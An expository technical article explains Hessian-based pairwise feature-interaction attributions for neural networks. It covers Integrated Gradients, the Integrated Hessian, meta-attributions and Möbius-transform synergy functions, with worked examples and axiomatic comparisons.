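# Measuring pairwise feature interactions in neural networks: Hessian-based attributions and how they divide a model's output

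## What a feature interaction is and what the Hessian says about it

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a number for how much it contributed to that output. Interaction attribution methods also give numbers to groups of features, most often pairs, whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Several of the pairwise methods for neural networks use the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the model's output.

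A neural network computes a function F, which takes a list of numbers x = (x1, …, xn) and returns a number. The features x1, …, xn may be the columns of a table, the pixels of an image, or the coordinates of word embeddings (the vectors that represent words inside a language model). A classifier returns one score per class, so the user picks a class and lets F be that class's score. The attribution describes the model's behaviour on one input, such as one patient or one photograph, rather than in general.

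A feature's contribution only makes sense relative to what the output would have been without that feature. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) compares this to how people blame a cause for an outcome by implicitly imagining the situation without that cause. In a network, a reference input called the baseline, x', represents the feature's absence. The paper uses a black image as the baseline for vision models and an all-zero embedding for text. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists other common choices, including the population mean and a blurred copy of the image.

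With a baseline in place, the attributions divide the difference F(x) − F(x'). If a model predicts a risk of 0.30 for a patient and 0.10 for the baseline patient, the attributions sum to 0.20. The change in feature i is Δi = xi − x'i.

### Additive features and interacting features

Suppose a model computes F = x1 + 2x2, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). Changing only x1 from its baseline value to its input value raises the output by 1, changing only x2 raises it by 2, and changing both raises it by 3, so x1's share of the increase is clearly 1 and x2's is 2.

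Adding a product term gives F = x1 + 2x2 + 3x1x2. Changing x1 alone still increases F by 1, and changing x2 alone still increases it by 2, but changing both increases it by 6. The extra 3 appears only when both features change.

A function is additive in two features if it is the sum of one part that does not involve the first feature and another part that does not involve the second. If no such split exists, the features interact. Tsang, Enouen and Liu (2021), in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction*, give this as the most common formal definition of interaction, and point out that features can interact without being multiplied. For example, sin(x1 + x2) contains no product, but no sum of a function of x1 and a function of x2 equals it. Their everyday examples of interacting features are the words "not" and "good" in a film review, and the image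 patches that show a dog's ears, nose and eyes.

Interaction in this sense is a property of F. Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025), in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, stress that it differs from correlation between the features. Height and weight, for example, can be strongly correlated in a data set and still enter a model additively. Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, warn that even a very accurate model can contain substantial interactions that are absent from the true relationship, particularly where features are highly correlated.

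### The gradient, the Hessian and the mixed partial derivative

The gradient of F is the list of its slopes, ∂F/∂xi, one per feature. Each slope is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed.

The Hessian of F is the n × n table of its second derivatives. Each diagonal entry measures how the slope in one feature changes with that same feature, which is ordinary curvature. Each off-diagonal entry, ∂²F/∂xi∂xj, is a mixed partial derivative, which measures the rate at which the slope in feature i changes with feature j.

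In the example above, the slope in x1 is 1 + 3x2, which depends on x2, and the mixed partial is 3. The function F = x1² + x2² is curved, with both diagonal entries of its Hessian equal to 2, but it is additive, so its mixed partial is 0.

For smooth functions, the connection between the mixed partial and additivity is exact. If F is the sum of a part without feature i and a part without feature j, differentiating once in each feature removes both parts, so the mixed partial is zero. Proving the converse takes two integrations, and *Optimal value functions for weakly coupled systems* (2011) gives a short version of the proof. Suppose the mixed partial is zero throughout a box-shaped region that contains the baseline, and write z for the other features.

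1. The slope in xi cannot change as xj moves, so at every point it equals the slope at xj = x'j.
2. Adding up that slope from x'i to xi gives F(xi, xj, z) − F(x'i, xj, z) = F(xi, x'j, z) − F(x'i, x'j, z).
3. Rearranging, F(xi, xj, z) = F(x'i, xj, z) + [F(xi, x'j, z) − F(x'i, x'j, z)].

The first term on the right does not involve xi, and the bracket does not involve xj. That is the required split.

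The mixed partial must be zero throughout a region, not just at one point, to rule out an interaction there. For example, the function x1²x2² has mixed partial 4x1x2, which is zero at the origin even though the features interact in any region around it. Friedman and Popescu therefore define two numeric features as interacting if the square of their mixed partial, averaged over the data, is greater than zero. Squaring stops positive and negative values from cancelling.

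A non-zero mixed partial can also come from an interaction among more than two features. In x1x2x3, the mixed partial for features 1 and 2 is x3. Every pair registers as interacting, even though the product is non-zero only when all three features are present.

### Integrated Gradients

Most of the pairwise methods build on a first-order method, Integrated Gradients (IG), which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced. It gives feature i the amount

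IGi(x) = (xi − x'i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xi (x' + α(x − x')) dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x' + α(x − x') moves in a straight line from the baseline x' to the input x, and at any α every feature has completed the same fraction of its change. The integral averages the output's slope in feature i along this line, and multiplying by Δi = xi − x'i converts that average into an amount of output.

The method averages the slope along the line because the slope at the input alone can be misleading. Sundararajan and colleagues use a one-feature network, F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) is the larger of z and 0. The output rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1, then stays flat up to the input at x = 2. The gradient at the input is therefore zero and would give the feature no credit. Along the line from 0 to 2, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is 1/2. Multiplying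 by Δ = 2 gives the full change of 1.

In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, and they recommend checking that the attributions add up to approximately F(x) − F(x').

That check relies on one of four basic axioms that IG satisfies:

- **Completeness:** the attributions sum to F(x) − F(x').
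- **Linearity:** the attributions for aF + bG are a times those for F plus b times those for G.
- **Null feature:** a feature that F does not depend on receives zero.
- **Symmetry:** if swapping two features never changes F, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they receive equal attributions.

Completeness allows a reader to interpret a score as a portion of the change in output, as Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note in *Distributing Synergy Functions*. Symmetry is the reason for using a straight line. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that, among methods that integrate slopes along a single path, only the one that uses a straight path preserves symmetry.

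### What Integrated Gradients hides

Consider F = x1x2 at the input (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0). On the straight line from the baseline to the input, both features equal α, which goes from 0 to 1. The slope of F in x1 is x2, so it equals α and averages 1/2 along the line. Multiplying this average by the change in feature 1, Δ1 = 1, gives feature 1 an attribution of 1/2. By symmetry, feature 2 also receives 1/2.

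The additive function (x1 + x2)/2 has a constant slope of 1/2 in each feature, so the attributions are again 1/2 and 1/2. The two functions agree at the baseline and at the input, but not in between:

| Input | x1x2 | (x1 + x2)/2 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1/2 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1/2 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

The attributions alone don't show whether removing feature 2 would halve the output or reduce it to zero. Butler and colleagues make the same point with a model of bicycle rentals. If the model's sensitivity to wind speed depends on the temperature, the attributions for the two features don't show that dependence.

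Effects can also cancel. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2021) examines a network that represents exclusive-or (XOR), whose output is high when exactly one of two features is on and low otherwise. With the all-zero baseline, IG gives both features zero at (0, 0), where the input equals the baseline. It also gives both features zero at (1, 1), where each feature alone would raise the output but the two together bring it back down. The formula x1 + x2 − 2x1x2, which has the same four values, shows why. At (α, α) on the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the slope in x1 is 1 − 2α, which falls from 1 to −1 and averages zero.

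Sundararajan and colleagues were open about this gap, and wrote in their conclusion that they had not addressed interactions between the input features.

### Why the Hessian at the input is a poor score

The obvious remedy is to compute the Hessian at x and read off the mixed partials. Tsang and colleagues trace the use of mixed partials to extract interactions back to work on logit and probit models in 2003 and on small sigmoid networks in 2006.

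In *Learning Global Pairwise Interactions with Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cui, Marttinen and Kaski (2019) used the Hessian with Bayesian networks, whose weights follow a probability distribution and so allow an estimate of uncertainty. For a model with a single product term β12x1x2, the mixed partial is exactly β12. For other interactions it varies with the input, so it has to be averaged over the data. Averaging absolute values misses few interactions, but noise produces false ones. Averaging first and then taking the absolute value cancels the noise, but it also cancels real interactions that are positive in one region and negative in another. Cui and colleagues compromised by clustering the data, averaging within each cluster, and then combining the absolute values. On simulated data with eight features and seven interacting pairs, a version with 11 clusters ranked the true pairs clearly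 better than the competing methods.

This is a sensible way to find pairs that interact somewhere in a model. *H-Sets*, a 2026 method for image classifiers, still uses the Hessian for detection, then merges the pairs into larger groups. Dividing up a single output is a different task, for which the Hessian at the input has several defects.

The Hessian is local, meaning that it describes the interaction only at the point where it is evaluated. For sin(x1 + x2) with baseline (0, 0) and input (π/2, π/2), moving either feature alone raises the output from 0 to 1, but moving both leaves it at 0. The interaction is therefore 0 − 1 − 1 = −2, as large in magnitude as the two separate effects combined. Yet the mixed partial, −sin(x1 + x2), is zero at the input.

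The mixed partial also has the wrong units for a share of the output. In a model of house prices, the mixed partial for floor area and age is in euros per square metre per year, and switching to square feet divides it by nearly 11 even though the houses are the same. Multiplying by ΔiΔj gives a score in euros, but that score is still not a share of the output. For x1²x2² at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, the mixed partial is 4 and both changes are 1, so the score is 4, although the whole output changes by only 1.

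Saturation, which led Sundararajan and colleagues to integrate the gradient, is also a problem for the Hessian. A classifier's output often flattens out at high confidence. In the XOR network of Janizek and colleagues, the output is flat around every data point, so the Hessian is zero at every sample, even though the interaction is all the network has learned. They raise this as an objection to Cui and colleagues' use of the input Hessian. Their own method, the Integrated Hessian, instead averages second derivatives between the baseline and the input.

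ReLU networks raise a more basic problem because they are piecewise linear. Every second derivative is zero inside a linear piece and generally does not exist at the boundaries between pieces. For example, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) behaves like a logical "and" on binary inputs, since it is 1 at (1, 1) and 0 at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Yet its Hessian is zero everywhere except on the line x1 + x2 = 1, where it is undefined. The proof above does not apply, because it needs the second derivative to exist throughout the region. A zero Hessian at an input is therefore no evidence that such a network is additive, and any method based on second derivatives has to smooth the network first.

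### Dividing a joint effect

Averaging over a path can deal with locality and saturation, but it doesn't settle which features should receive credit for a joint effect. This question arises even when attributing to single features. Sundararajan and colleagues consider min(x1, x2) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), where the output rises by 1. IG credits all of it to x1, because x1 is the smaller feature along the whole line. The Shapley value, which switches features from baseline to input one at a time and averages over every order, gives each feature 1/2. Both methods satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result to the other seems "somewhat subjective".

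When features act together, a pairwise method must also divide their joint effect between the pair and the individual features. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example F = 2x1 − 3x2 + x1x3 − 15, with input (1, 1, 1) and a zero baseline. A pairwise method might assign 2 to feature 1, −3 to feature 2 and 1 to the pair of features 1 and 3. These values sum to zero, which is the correct total, since F is −15 at both points. A method that left half of the product with the single features would assign 2.25 to feature 1, −3 to feature 2, 0.25 to feature 3 and 0.5 to the pair. These values also sum to zero, so both divisions satisfy completeness, and it can't be used to choose between them.

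## How the Integrated Hessian divides an output

The Integrated Hessian (IH) leaves half of the product x1x3 with the single features. Janizek and colleagues built IH by applying Integrated Gradients to its own output, and that half, like all the other shares, follows from this step.

### Applying Integrated Gradients twice

IG assigns feature i a number at every input x, so IGi is a function of the input, like F. If F is smooth enough, IGi also has a gradient, and IG can divide IGi(x) among the features the same way it divides F(x). Feature j's share of IGi(x) is Γij(x).

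Take F = x1x2 with a zero baseline. At a general input, IG gives each feature x1x2/2. That function is half of F, so applying IG to it gives x1x2/4 to feature 1 and x1x2/4 to feature 2. At the input (1, 1) every entry is 1/4:

| Attribution to divide | Share of x1 | Share of x2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| IG2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The general formula for two different features takes three steps.

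1. Differentiate IGi with respect to xj. A small change in xj moves the point at fraction α of the line by only α times as much, so the derivative is Δi ∫₀¹ α ∂²F/∂xi∂xj (x' + α(x − x')) dα.
2. Average this derivative along the line from x' to x, as IG requires. At fraction β of the line, the change in feature i is only βΔi, and the point a fraction α of the way there is x' + αβ(x − x').
3. Multiply by Δj.

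The result is

Γij(x) = ΔiΔj ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ ∂²F/∂xi∂xj (x' + αβ(x − x')) dα dβ

When i = j, the first step has an extra part, because IGi also depends on xi through the factor Δi in front of its integral. The product rule then gives

Γii(x) = Δi ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xi (x' + αβ(x − x')) dα dβ + Δi² ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ ∂²F/∂xi² (x' + αβ(x − x')) dα dβ

(Janizek and colleagues print ∂xi∂xj in the last term, where they mean ∂xi².) The first step moves a derivative inside an integral, which is valid if F has continuous first and second derivatives. Networks built from sigmoid, softplus or GELU units meet this condition, but ReLU networks do not. The same condition means the order of differentiation doesn't matter, so Γij = Γji.

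Because IG is complete, applying it to the function IGi gives shares Γi1, Γi2, … that sum to IGi(x) − IGi(x'). IGi(x') is zero because the change in feature i is zero at the baseline, so row i of the table sums to IGi(x). By completeness again, the IGi(x) sum to F(x) − F(x'), and so does the whole table. The diagonal entry Γii, which Janizek and colleagues call the main effect of feature i, equals IGi(x) minus the other entries in row i.

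Each pair of features appears twice in the table, as Γij and as Γji. Janizek and colleagues report the ordered entry Γij, while Lundstrom and Razaviyayn report a single pair term, 2Γij, so readers have to check which quantity a paper uses before comparing numbers. For x1x2 at (1, 1), the ordered entry is 1/4, the same as each main effect, and the pair term is 1/2, the same as both main effects together. A heat map of the full table shows the ordered entries, so a pair looks half as important next to a main effect as it does in a list of pair terms.

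### One integral along a straight line

The formula for Γij has two integrals, but α and β enter the integrand only through their product. Butler and colleagues explain that this is because scaling the difference between the input and the baseline by s and then by t is the same as scaling it once by st. The substitution u = αβ reduces the double integral to a single one.

1. For a fixed β, replace α with u. As α goes from 0 to 1, u goes from 0 to β, and dα = du/β.
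2. Swap the order of integration. For a fixed u, β now goes from u to 1, and the integral of 1/β over that range is −ln u.

The pair term is therefore

2Γij(x) = 2ΔiΔj ∫₀¹ u(−ln u) ∂²F/∂xi∂xj (x' + u(x − x')) du

The pair term is a weighted sum of the mixed partial derivative along the straight line from the baseline to the input, multiplied by the changes in the two features. The weight u(−ln u) is zero at both ends of the line, so the Hessian at the input itself contributes nothing. The weight peaks at u = 1/e, about 37% of the way from the baseline to the input, and about 60% of the total weight is in the half of the line nearer the baseline.

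The weight integrates to 1/4, and the factor of 2 doubles this to 1/2. If the mixed partial is a constant c, the pair term is cΔiΔj/2. Changing both features then adds cΔiΔj beyond their separate effects, so IH assigns half of this joint effect to the pair.

For sin(x1 + x2), with baseline (0, 0) and input (π/2, π/2), the mixed partial is zero at the input, but along the line it is −sin(πu), which is negative everywhere between the endpoints. The integral gives a pair term of about −0.93 and main effects of about 0.46 each, and the three terms correctly sum to zero. IH therefore detects the interaction that the input Hessian misses. Switching the features on one at a time instead gives 1 for each feature and −2 for the pair.

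The difference arises because IH never evaluates the model at (π/2, 0) or (0, π/2), where only one feature has changed. If two models have the same first and second derivatives everywhere on the line, IH gives them identical tables, however much they differ elsewhere.

The single integral is also simpler to compute. Janizek and colleagues approximate the double integral with a grid of values for α and β, but every pair of values gives a point on the same line, so a single weighted sum over u estimates the same quantity.

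The main effect reduces in the same way:

Γii(x) = Δi ∫₀¹ (−ln u) ∂F/∂xi (x' + u(x − x')) du + Δi² ∫₀¹ u(−ln u) ∂²F/∂xi² (x' + u(x − x')) du

The first part weights the slope in feature i by −ln u, which integrates to 1 but grows without limit as the point on the line approaches the baseline. That slope also depends on the other features, which change along the line too. A main effect in IH can therefore include contributions that exist only because another feature has changed.

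### The rule for monomials

For a monomial such as x1³x2 with a zero baseline, we can calculate exactly how the Integrated Hessian divides the output. We write m1, m2, … for the monomial's exponents and |m| for their sum, which is 4 in this example. For any other baseline x', xi − x'i replaces xi.

At fraction t of the line, every feature has t times its final value. Differentiating the monomial in xi brings down a factor mi and removes one power of xi, so the slope is mi × t^(|m|−1) × (the monomial's value at x)/xi. The average of t^(|m|−1) between 0 and 1 is 1/|m|. Multiplying by xi gives

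IGi = (mi/|m|) × the monomial

IG thus shares a monomial in proportion to its exponents. What it gives feature i is the same monomial multiplied by a constant, so a second application to feature j only multiplies by mj/|m|. For IH, this means:

- the main effect of feature i is mi²/|m|² times the monomial's value
- the pair term for features i and j is 2mimj/|m|² times the monomial's value

The shares sum to 1 because they are the terms in the expansion of (m1 + m2 + …)², divided by |m|². The following examples have every feature equal to 1, so that each monomial also equals 1:

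| Monomial | Main effects | Pair terms |
|---|---|---|
| x1x2 | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2 |
| x1²x2² | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2 |
| x1x2² | 1/9, 4/9 | 4/9 |
| x1¹⁰⁰x2 | 0.980, 0.0001 | 0.020 |
| x1x2x3 | 1/9 each | 2/9 each |

For a monomial in two features, IH gives the pair at most half of the value, and it gives half only when the exponents are equal. The rest goes to the features' main effects, even though the monomial is zero whenever either feature is at its baseline. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn object that main effects should receive none of the monomial.

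They defend gradient-based methods with their own example, x1¹⁰⁰x2. At the input (2, 2) the output is 2¹⁰¹, and the Shapley value gives each feature half. They find this intuitively wrong because x1 has a far higher power, and they prefer IG's split of 100/101 to 1/101. That split is reasonable for dividing credit between two single features, but IH applies the same proportions a second time, which makes 98% of the output a main effect of x1. A reader could conclude that x2 hardly matters, even though setting x2 to its baseline would remove the entire output.

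The monomial rule extends to analytic functions. An analytic function F equals its Taylor series around the baseline, which is a sum of monomial terms. IH is linear, so its values for a Taylor polynomial are the sums of its values for the individual terms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that these sums converge to the IH values for F as the polynomial gains terms. They first show that the slopes of the Taylor polynomials converge to the slopes of F, so IG converges too. They then note that IGi is also analytic, with each Taylor coefficient multiplied by mi/|m|, so the same argument holds when IG is applied a second time.

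By their general theorem, any linear method with this convergence property is fully determined by what it does to monomials. For IH, the pair term of any analytic model is the model's Taylor series at the baseline, with each term multiplied by 2mimj/|m|². Networks with sigmoid activations and softmax outputs are analytic, and replacing each ReLU with a smooth approximation makes ReLU networks analytic too.

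### Groups of three or more

Janizek and colleagues remark that applying IG to itself k times would give interactions of order k, but they do not pursue the idea. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn develop it by taking every sequence of k features, with repeats allowed, and applying IG once for each feature in the sequence. The score of a group T is the sum of the results for the sequences that contain every member of T and no other feature. For T = {1, 2} and k = 3, the six sequences are 112, 121, 211, 122, 212 and 221.

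For a monomial, each application of Integrated Gradients multiplies the share by another mi/|m|, where mi is the exponent of feature i and |m| is the sum of the exponents. After k applications, the share of group T is M/|m|^k, where M is the sum of the terms in the expansion of (m1 + m2 + …)^k that contain the exponents of every feature in T and no others. At order 3, x1x2x3 has 27 sequences of features, each with a share of 1/27. Each single feature receives 1/27, each pair 6/27, and the group of three 6/27. The product is zero unless all three features are non-zero, but the group of three receives only 2/9 of it.

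Raising the order shrinks the shares of smaller groups without removing them. For x1x2 at (1, 1), each main effect is 1/4 at order 2, 1/8 at order 3 and 1/1,024 at order 10, and the pair receives the rest.

Butler and colleagues also reach this construction, but by treating the attribution for feature i as an operator Ai that, like differentiation, takes one function and returns another. A second-order attribution is then the composition AiAjF, and a third-order one is AiAjAkF. From this definition they derive linearity, symmetry (AiAjF = AjAiF), and a marginalization rule, which states that summing over the last index gives the attributions of the order below. For an additive model, they show that AiAjF is zero for every pair of distinct features, and that applying Ai twice gives the same result as applying it once, which is the change in the part of the model that depends on xi.

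They also draw the result as a graph, with a node for each feature, an edge for each non-zero pair, and a loop from each node to itself for its main effect. The value at node i is the sum of the values on its loop and edges, where the edge to node j contributes only the entry (i, j) rather than the sum of (i, j) and (j, i).

To test the construction, they generated 500 noisy samples from

F = 3x1x2x3 + x4 + x5 + x5x6 + x6x7x8

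and fitted a Gaussian process, a flexible regression model with smooth predictions. They computed first-order attributions directly, from the Hessian formulas, and by composing two IG operators, and the three results were approximately equal. The second-order attributions matched the interactions in the formula, and so did the third-order ones.

Third-order terms can distinguish functions that second-order terms cannot. With a zero baseline and all features equal to 1, the function 3x1x2x3 has a main effect of 1/3 for each of its three features and a pair term of 2/3 for each pair. The function (4/3)(x1x2 + x1x3 + x2x3) − (1/3)(x1 + x2 + x3) has the same main effects and pair terms at that point, although it contains no three-way interaction. At third order, the group of three features receives 2/3 from the first function and 0 from the second.

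Butler and colleagues then fitted a model to 416 house sales in Taipei and explained its valuations of three houses. The attributions differed between the houses, but the graphs were similar, with distance to the metro, number of nearby shops and latitude acting jointly. No ground truth exists for this model. The model passes a quadratic function of the features through an S-shaped curve, which can make features interact even when their effects are additive before the curve is applied.

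### What the axioms leave open

Janizek and colleagues support IH with a list of axioms, most of which carry the axioms of IG over to pairs:

- Interaction completeness: all the entries Γij sum to F(x) − F(x').
- Self-completeness: if feature i has no interaction with any other feature, its main effect equals its IG value.
- Interaction sensitivity: if only features i and j differ from the baseline, then Γii + Γjj + 2Γij accounts for the whole change in output, and every entry that involves another feature is zero.
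- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function receive the same scores, whatever their internal structure.
- Interaction linearity: every entry Γij is linear in F, as IG is.
- Interaction symmetry: Γij = Γji.
- Symmetry preservation: if features i and j meet the conditions of IG's symmetry axiom, then Γki = Γkj for any feature k.

The last axiom holds when k is a third feature, but it can fail when k is i or j. For F = x1 + x2 at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, the two features are interchangeable, yet Γ11 = 1 and Γ12 = 0. The proof relies on IGk being symmetric in features i and j, but IG1 is not symmetric in features 1 and 2.

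Some competing methods violate these properties. *Neural Interaction Detection* (Tsang et al., 2017) infers interactions from the weights of a network's first layer. This violates implementation invariance, because two networks can compute the same function with different first layers. The Hessian at the input violates completeness.

However, the axioms do not uniquely determine IH. Multiplying every off-diagonal entry by any number λ, then adjusting each main effect so that its row still sums to IGi, produces a table that also satisfies every axiom in the list, including symmetry preservation for a third feature. With λ = 0, every interaction score is zero in any model. For x1x2, λ = 2 assigns the whole output to the pair and nothing to the main effects, while λ = −1 gives the pair a score of −1/2 at (1, 1) and each feature a main effect of 3/4.

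Satisfying these axioms therefore doesn't guarantee that a pair term has the right size, or even the right sign. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that IH is unique, but one of the conditions in their proof is the monomial rule itself, so the result gives no further reason to split x1x2 into 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2.

### Two readings of an entry

Janizek and colleagues interpret Γij in two ways. The first is as the joint contribution of features i and j to the output, which interaction completeness supports. The second is as the part of feature i's importance that is due to feature j, which follows from the definition of Γij as a share of IGi. Only the second matches the single entry Γij, because the pair's joint contribution includes both Γij and Γji and so equals 2Γij.

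The exclusive-or formula x1 + x2 − 2x1x2 illustrates both readings. At (1, 1), IG gives each feature zero, while IH gives each feature a main effect of 1/2 and each of the two ordered entries a value of −1/2. If the entries are read as a joint contribution, the pair lowers the output by 1, which cancels the two main effects. If they are read as an account of importance, feature 1 has an attribution of zero because its own share of 1/2 is cancelled by a share of −1/2 due to feature 2. Janizek and colleagues also found a negative interaction at (1, 1) in their trained network, which distinguishes this input from (0, 0) where IG could not.

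Feature i's importance may depend on feature j more strongly than j's importance depends on i. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) measures the two directions separately, starting from any first-order attribution method. To measure how other features affect i, it keeps i at its input value, sets some of the other features to their baselines, and records i's attribution. Repeating this for every subset of the other features gives a cooperative game in which those features are the players and i's attribution is the payoff. The meta-attribution from j to i is j's Shapley value in this game, which is the average change in i's attribution when j switches from baseline to input. The individual effect of i is its attribution when every other feature is at its baseline.

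With only two features, the calculation is a single subtraction. Baniecki and colleagues work through F = x1 + x1x2² with a zero baseline. Write I for the value of x1x2². IG gives feature 1 x1 + I/3 and feature 2 2I/3. With x2 at its baseline, the attribution of feature 1 falls to x1, so I/3 of its importance is due to feature 2. With x1 at its baseline, feature 2 has no attribution left, so all 2I/3 of its importance is due to feature 1. Applied to IG in this way, their method is Meta-IG:

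| Quantity | IH | Meta-IG |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 alone | x1 + I/9 | x1 |
| Feature 2 alone | 4I/9 | 0 |
| Part of feature 1's importance due to feature 2 | 2I/9 | I/3 |
| Part of feature 2's importance due to feature 1 | 2I/9 | 2I/3 |

Both columns sum to x1 + I, and in both the parts for each feature sum to its IG value. Baniecki and colleagues call this property hierarchical efficiency and prove that it holds for their own method, IH, and several interaction methods based on the Shapley value. Hausken and Mohr had already decomposed one player's Shapley value among the other players in 2001. Baniecki and colleagues prove that this decomposition amounts to applying the Shapley value twice, just as IH applies IG twice.

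The columns differ because the second application of IG moves both features i and j back towards their baselines. Part of IGi therefore goes to feature i itself, even where it depends entirely on j. Baniecki and colleagues avoid this by keeping feature i fixed.

IH cannot be repaired without giving up one of its properties. If a table is symmetric, has rows that sum to the IG values, and gives x1x2² no main effects, then its off-diagonal entry must be I/3 in row 1 and 2I/3 in row 2. Symmetry requires these entries to be equal, which is impossible unless I is zero. Meta-IG gives up symmetry. Adding its two directions produces a single score for the pair, which Baniecki and colleagues prove is the pair term of Sum of Powers, a method by Lundstrom and Razaviyayn that assigns two-feature monomials entirely to their pair.

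Meta-IG is the more literal measure under the second reading, where the interaction is how much of feature 1's importance would disappear without feature 2. In the example, this is I/3, so IH's 2I/9 is too small. Meta-IG also needs only first derivatives, so it does not require a smooth network. However, it evaluates the model on many inputs with some features at their baselines. Baniecki and colleagues compute it exactly for fewer than 20 features and recommend sampling for 20 or more.

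The metagame also has the same limits as the method it starts from. If that method multiplies the gradient at the input by the input, the four parts for the same function sum to x1 + 3I instead of x1 + I, because the method does not satisfy completeness.

Two of their experiments are relevant to choosing between the readings. In one, they trained a transformer with 760 parameters to add and subtract integers between −9 and 9. IH detected the interaction between a minus sign and the number after it, but it also gave the minus sign a main effect, which they argue should be zero without that number.

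In the other, they explained models that score how well a caption matches an image. Each test image was a grid of four pictures, and each method's score was the share of interaction credit that linked each word to the correct picture, with 0.25 expected by chance. On the model CLIP, with all four objects in the caption, three first-order methods scored 0.25, and their metagame versions scored between 0.84 and 0.90. The first-order methods give each image patch one value for the whole caption, so they could not match words to pictures. Two existing second-order methods, which are a fairer comparison, scored 0.79 and 0.86.

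## Isolating the contribution of each group of features

The objection that IH gives single features too much credit requires an independent account of what each feature does alone and what a pair adds. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn base their account on the Möbius transform, a formula that compares a model's outputs as features switch between their baseline and input values.

### Switching features on and off

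Call a feature "on" when it has its input value and "off" when it has its baseline value. With two features, switching on feature 1 alone changes the output by F(x1, x2') − F(x1', x2'), and switching on feature 2 alone changes it by F(x1', x2) − F(x1', x2'). Subtracting both from the total change, F(x1, x2) − F(x1', x2'), leaves the part that appears only when both features are on:

F(x1, x2) − F(x1, x2') − F(x1', x2) + F(x1', x2')

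For a larger group S, write F[S] for the output when the features in S are on and all others are off. The group's own part is F[S] minus the parts of all the smaller groups inside it, including the empty group, whose part is F(x'). Working through these subtractions gives an alternating sum:

φS = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) F[T]

The sum runs over every group T inside S, including S itself and the empty group, and |S| and |T| are the numbers of features in S and T. For three features, the sum is the output with all three on, minus the three outputs with two on, plus the three outputs with one on, minus the baseline output. Each group's part is the output with only that group on, minus the parts of all the smaller groups inside it, so the parts of all groups add up to F(x).

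John Harsanyi introduced the same quantity into game theory in 1963, where it is one number per coalition of players and measures what the coalition earns beyond what the smaller coalitions within it earn. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn let the input x vary, which makes φS a function of x that they call the synergy function of S.

They illustrate it with F = a + b·x1² + c·sin x2 + d·x1x2² and a zero baseline:

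| Features on | Output |
|---|---|
| Neither | a |
| Feature 1 | a + b·x1² |
| Feature 2 | a + c·sin x2 |
| Both | a + b·x1² + c·sin x2 + d·x1x2² |

Subtracting a from the second and third rows gives φ1 = b·x1² and φ2 = c·sin x2. Subtracting the two middle rows from the last and adding the first gives the pair's contribution, φ12 = d·x1x2². The pair receives the whole product, whereas IH gives it 4/9 and assigns the rest to the single features.

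A pure interaction of a group of features is a function that depends on every feature in the group and no others, and is zero whenever any of them is at its baseline. Every synergy function is either a pure interaction of its group or zero. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that there is exactly one way to write any F as a sum of pure interactions of different groups. A monomial in the features' differences from their baselines is a pure interaction of the features it contains, so for an analytic model φ12 is the sum of all the Taylor terms that contain features 1 and 2 and no others.

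The synergy function does not use derivatives. For ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), the pair's synergy at (1, 1) is 1, even though the Hessian is zero or undefined everywhere.

### Four axioms that determine the synergy function

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that the synergy function is the only method that scores every group of features and satisfies four axioms:

- Completeness: the scores of all non-empty groups sum to F(x) − F(x').
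- Null feature: if F does not depend on a feature, every group that contains the feature scores zero.
- Linearity of zero-valued functions: if S scores zero for a function G, its score for F + G is the same as its score for F.
- Baseline test for interactions: if F stays constant when the features in S vary and all others are off, S scores zero.

The third axiom is weaker than the usual linearity axiom, so any linear method satisfies it.

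The proof starts by simplifying the function that S has to be scored on. The difference F − F[S] is zero whenever the features outside S are off, so S scores zero for it by the baseline test. By the third axiom, S has the same score for F as for F[S]. Induction on the size of the group then fixes every score:

1. For a single feature i, F[i] depends on no other feature, so every other group scores zero. By completeness, feature i receives the whole change, F[i] − F(x').
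2. Suppose the axioms fix the scores of all groups of up to k features, and let T have k + 1 features. F[T] depends only on the features in T, so only T and the groups inside it can have non-zero scores.
3. The scores of the smaller groups are already fixed, so completeness gives T whatever remains of F[T] − F(x').

This is the same subtraction that produces the Möbius transform. Two other methods from game theory, the Shapley-Taylor index and Faith-Shap, start from different axioms but also reduce to the Möbius transform when they score every group.

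### Why the Integrated Hessian fails the baseline test

In a model with two features, the only groups are single features and pairs, so the theorem applies directly to IH. IH is complete and linear, and it assigns zero to null features, so it can differ from the synergy function only by failing the baseline test. It fails that test for the function x1x2. When x2 is at its baseline of zero, the function is zero for every x1, so feature 1 alone should score zero, but IH gives it 1/4 at (1, 1).

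Many methods score only groups of up to k features, with k = 2 for IH. For these methods, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use a second version of the test, which requires that a pure interaction of a group S of at most k features give every smaller group inside S a score of zero. (They print the condition as T ⊆ S, which would also require S itself to score zero, but their later restatement and proofs exclude T = S.) Groups with a feature outside S already score zero by the null feature axiom, so by completeness S receives the whole interaction.

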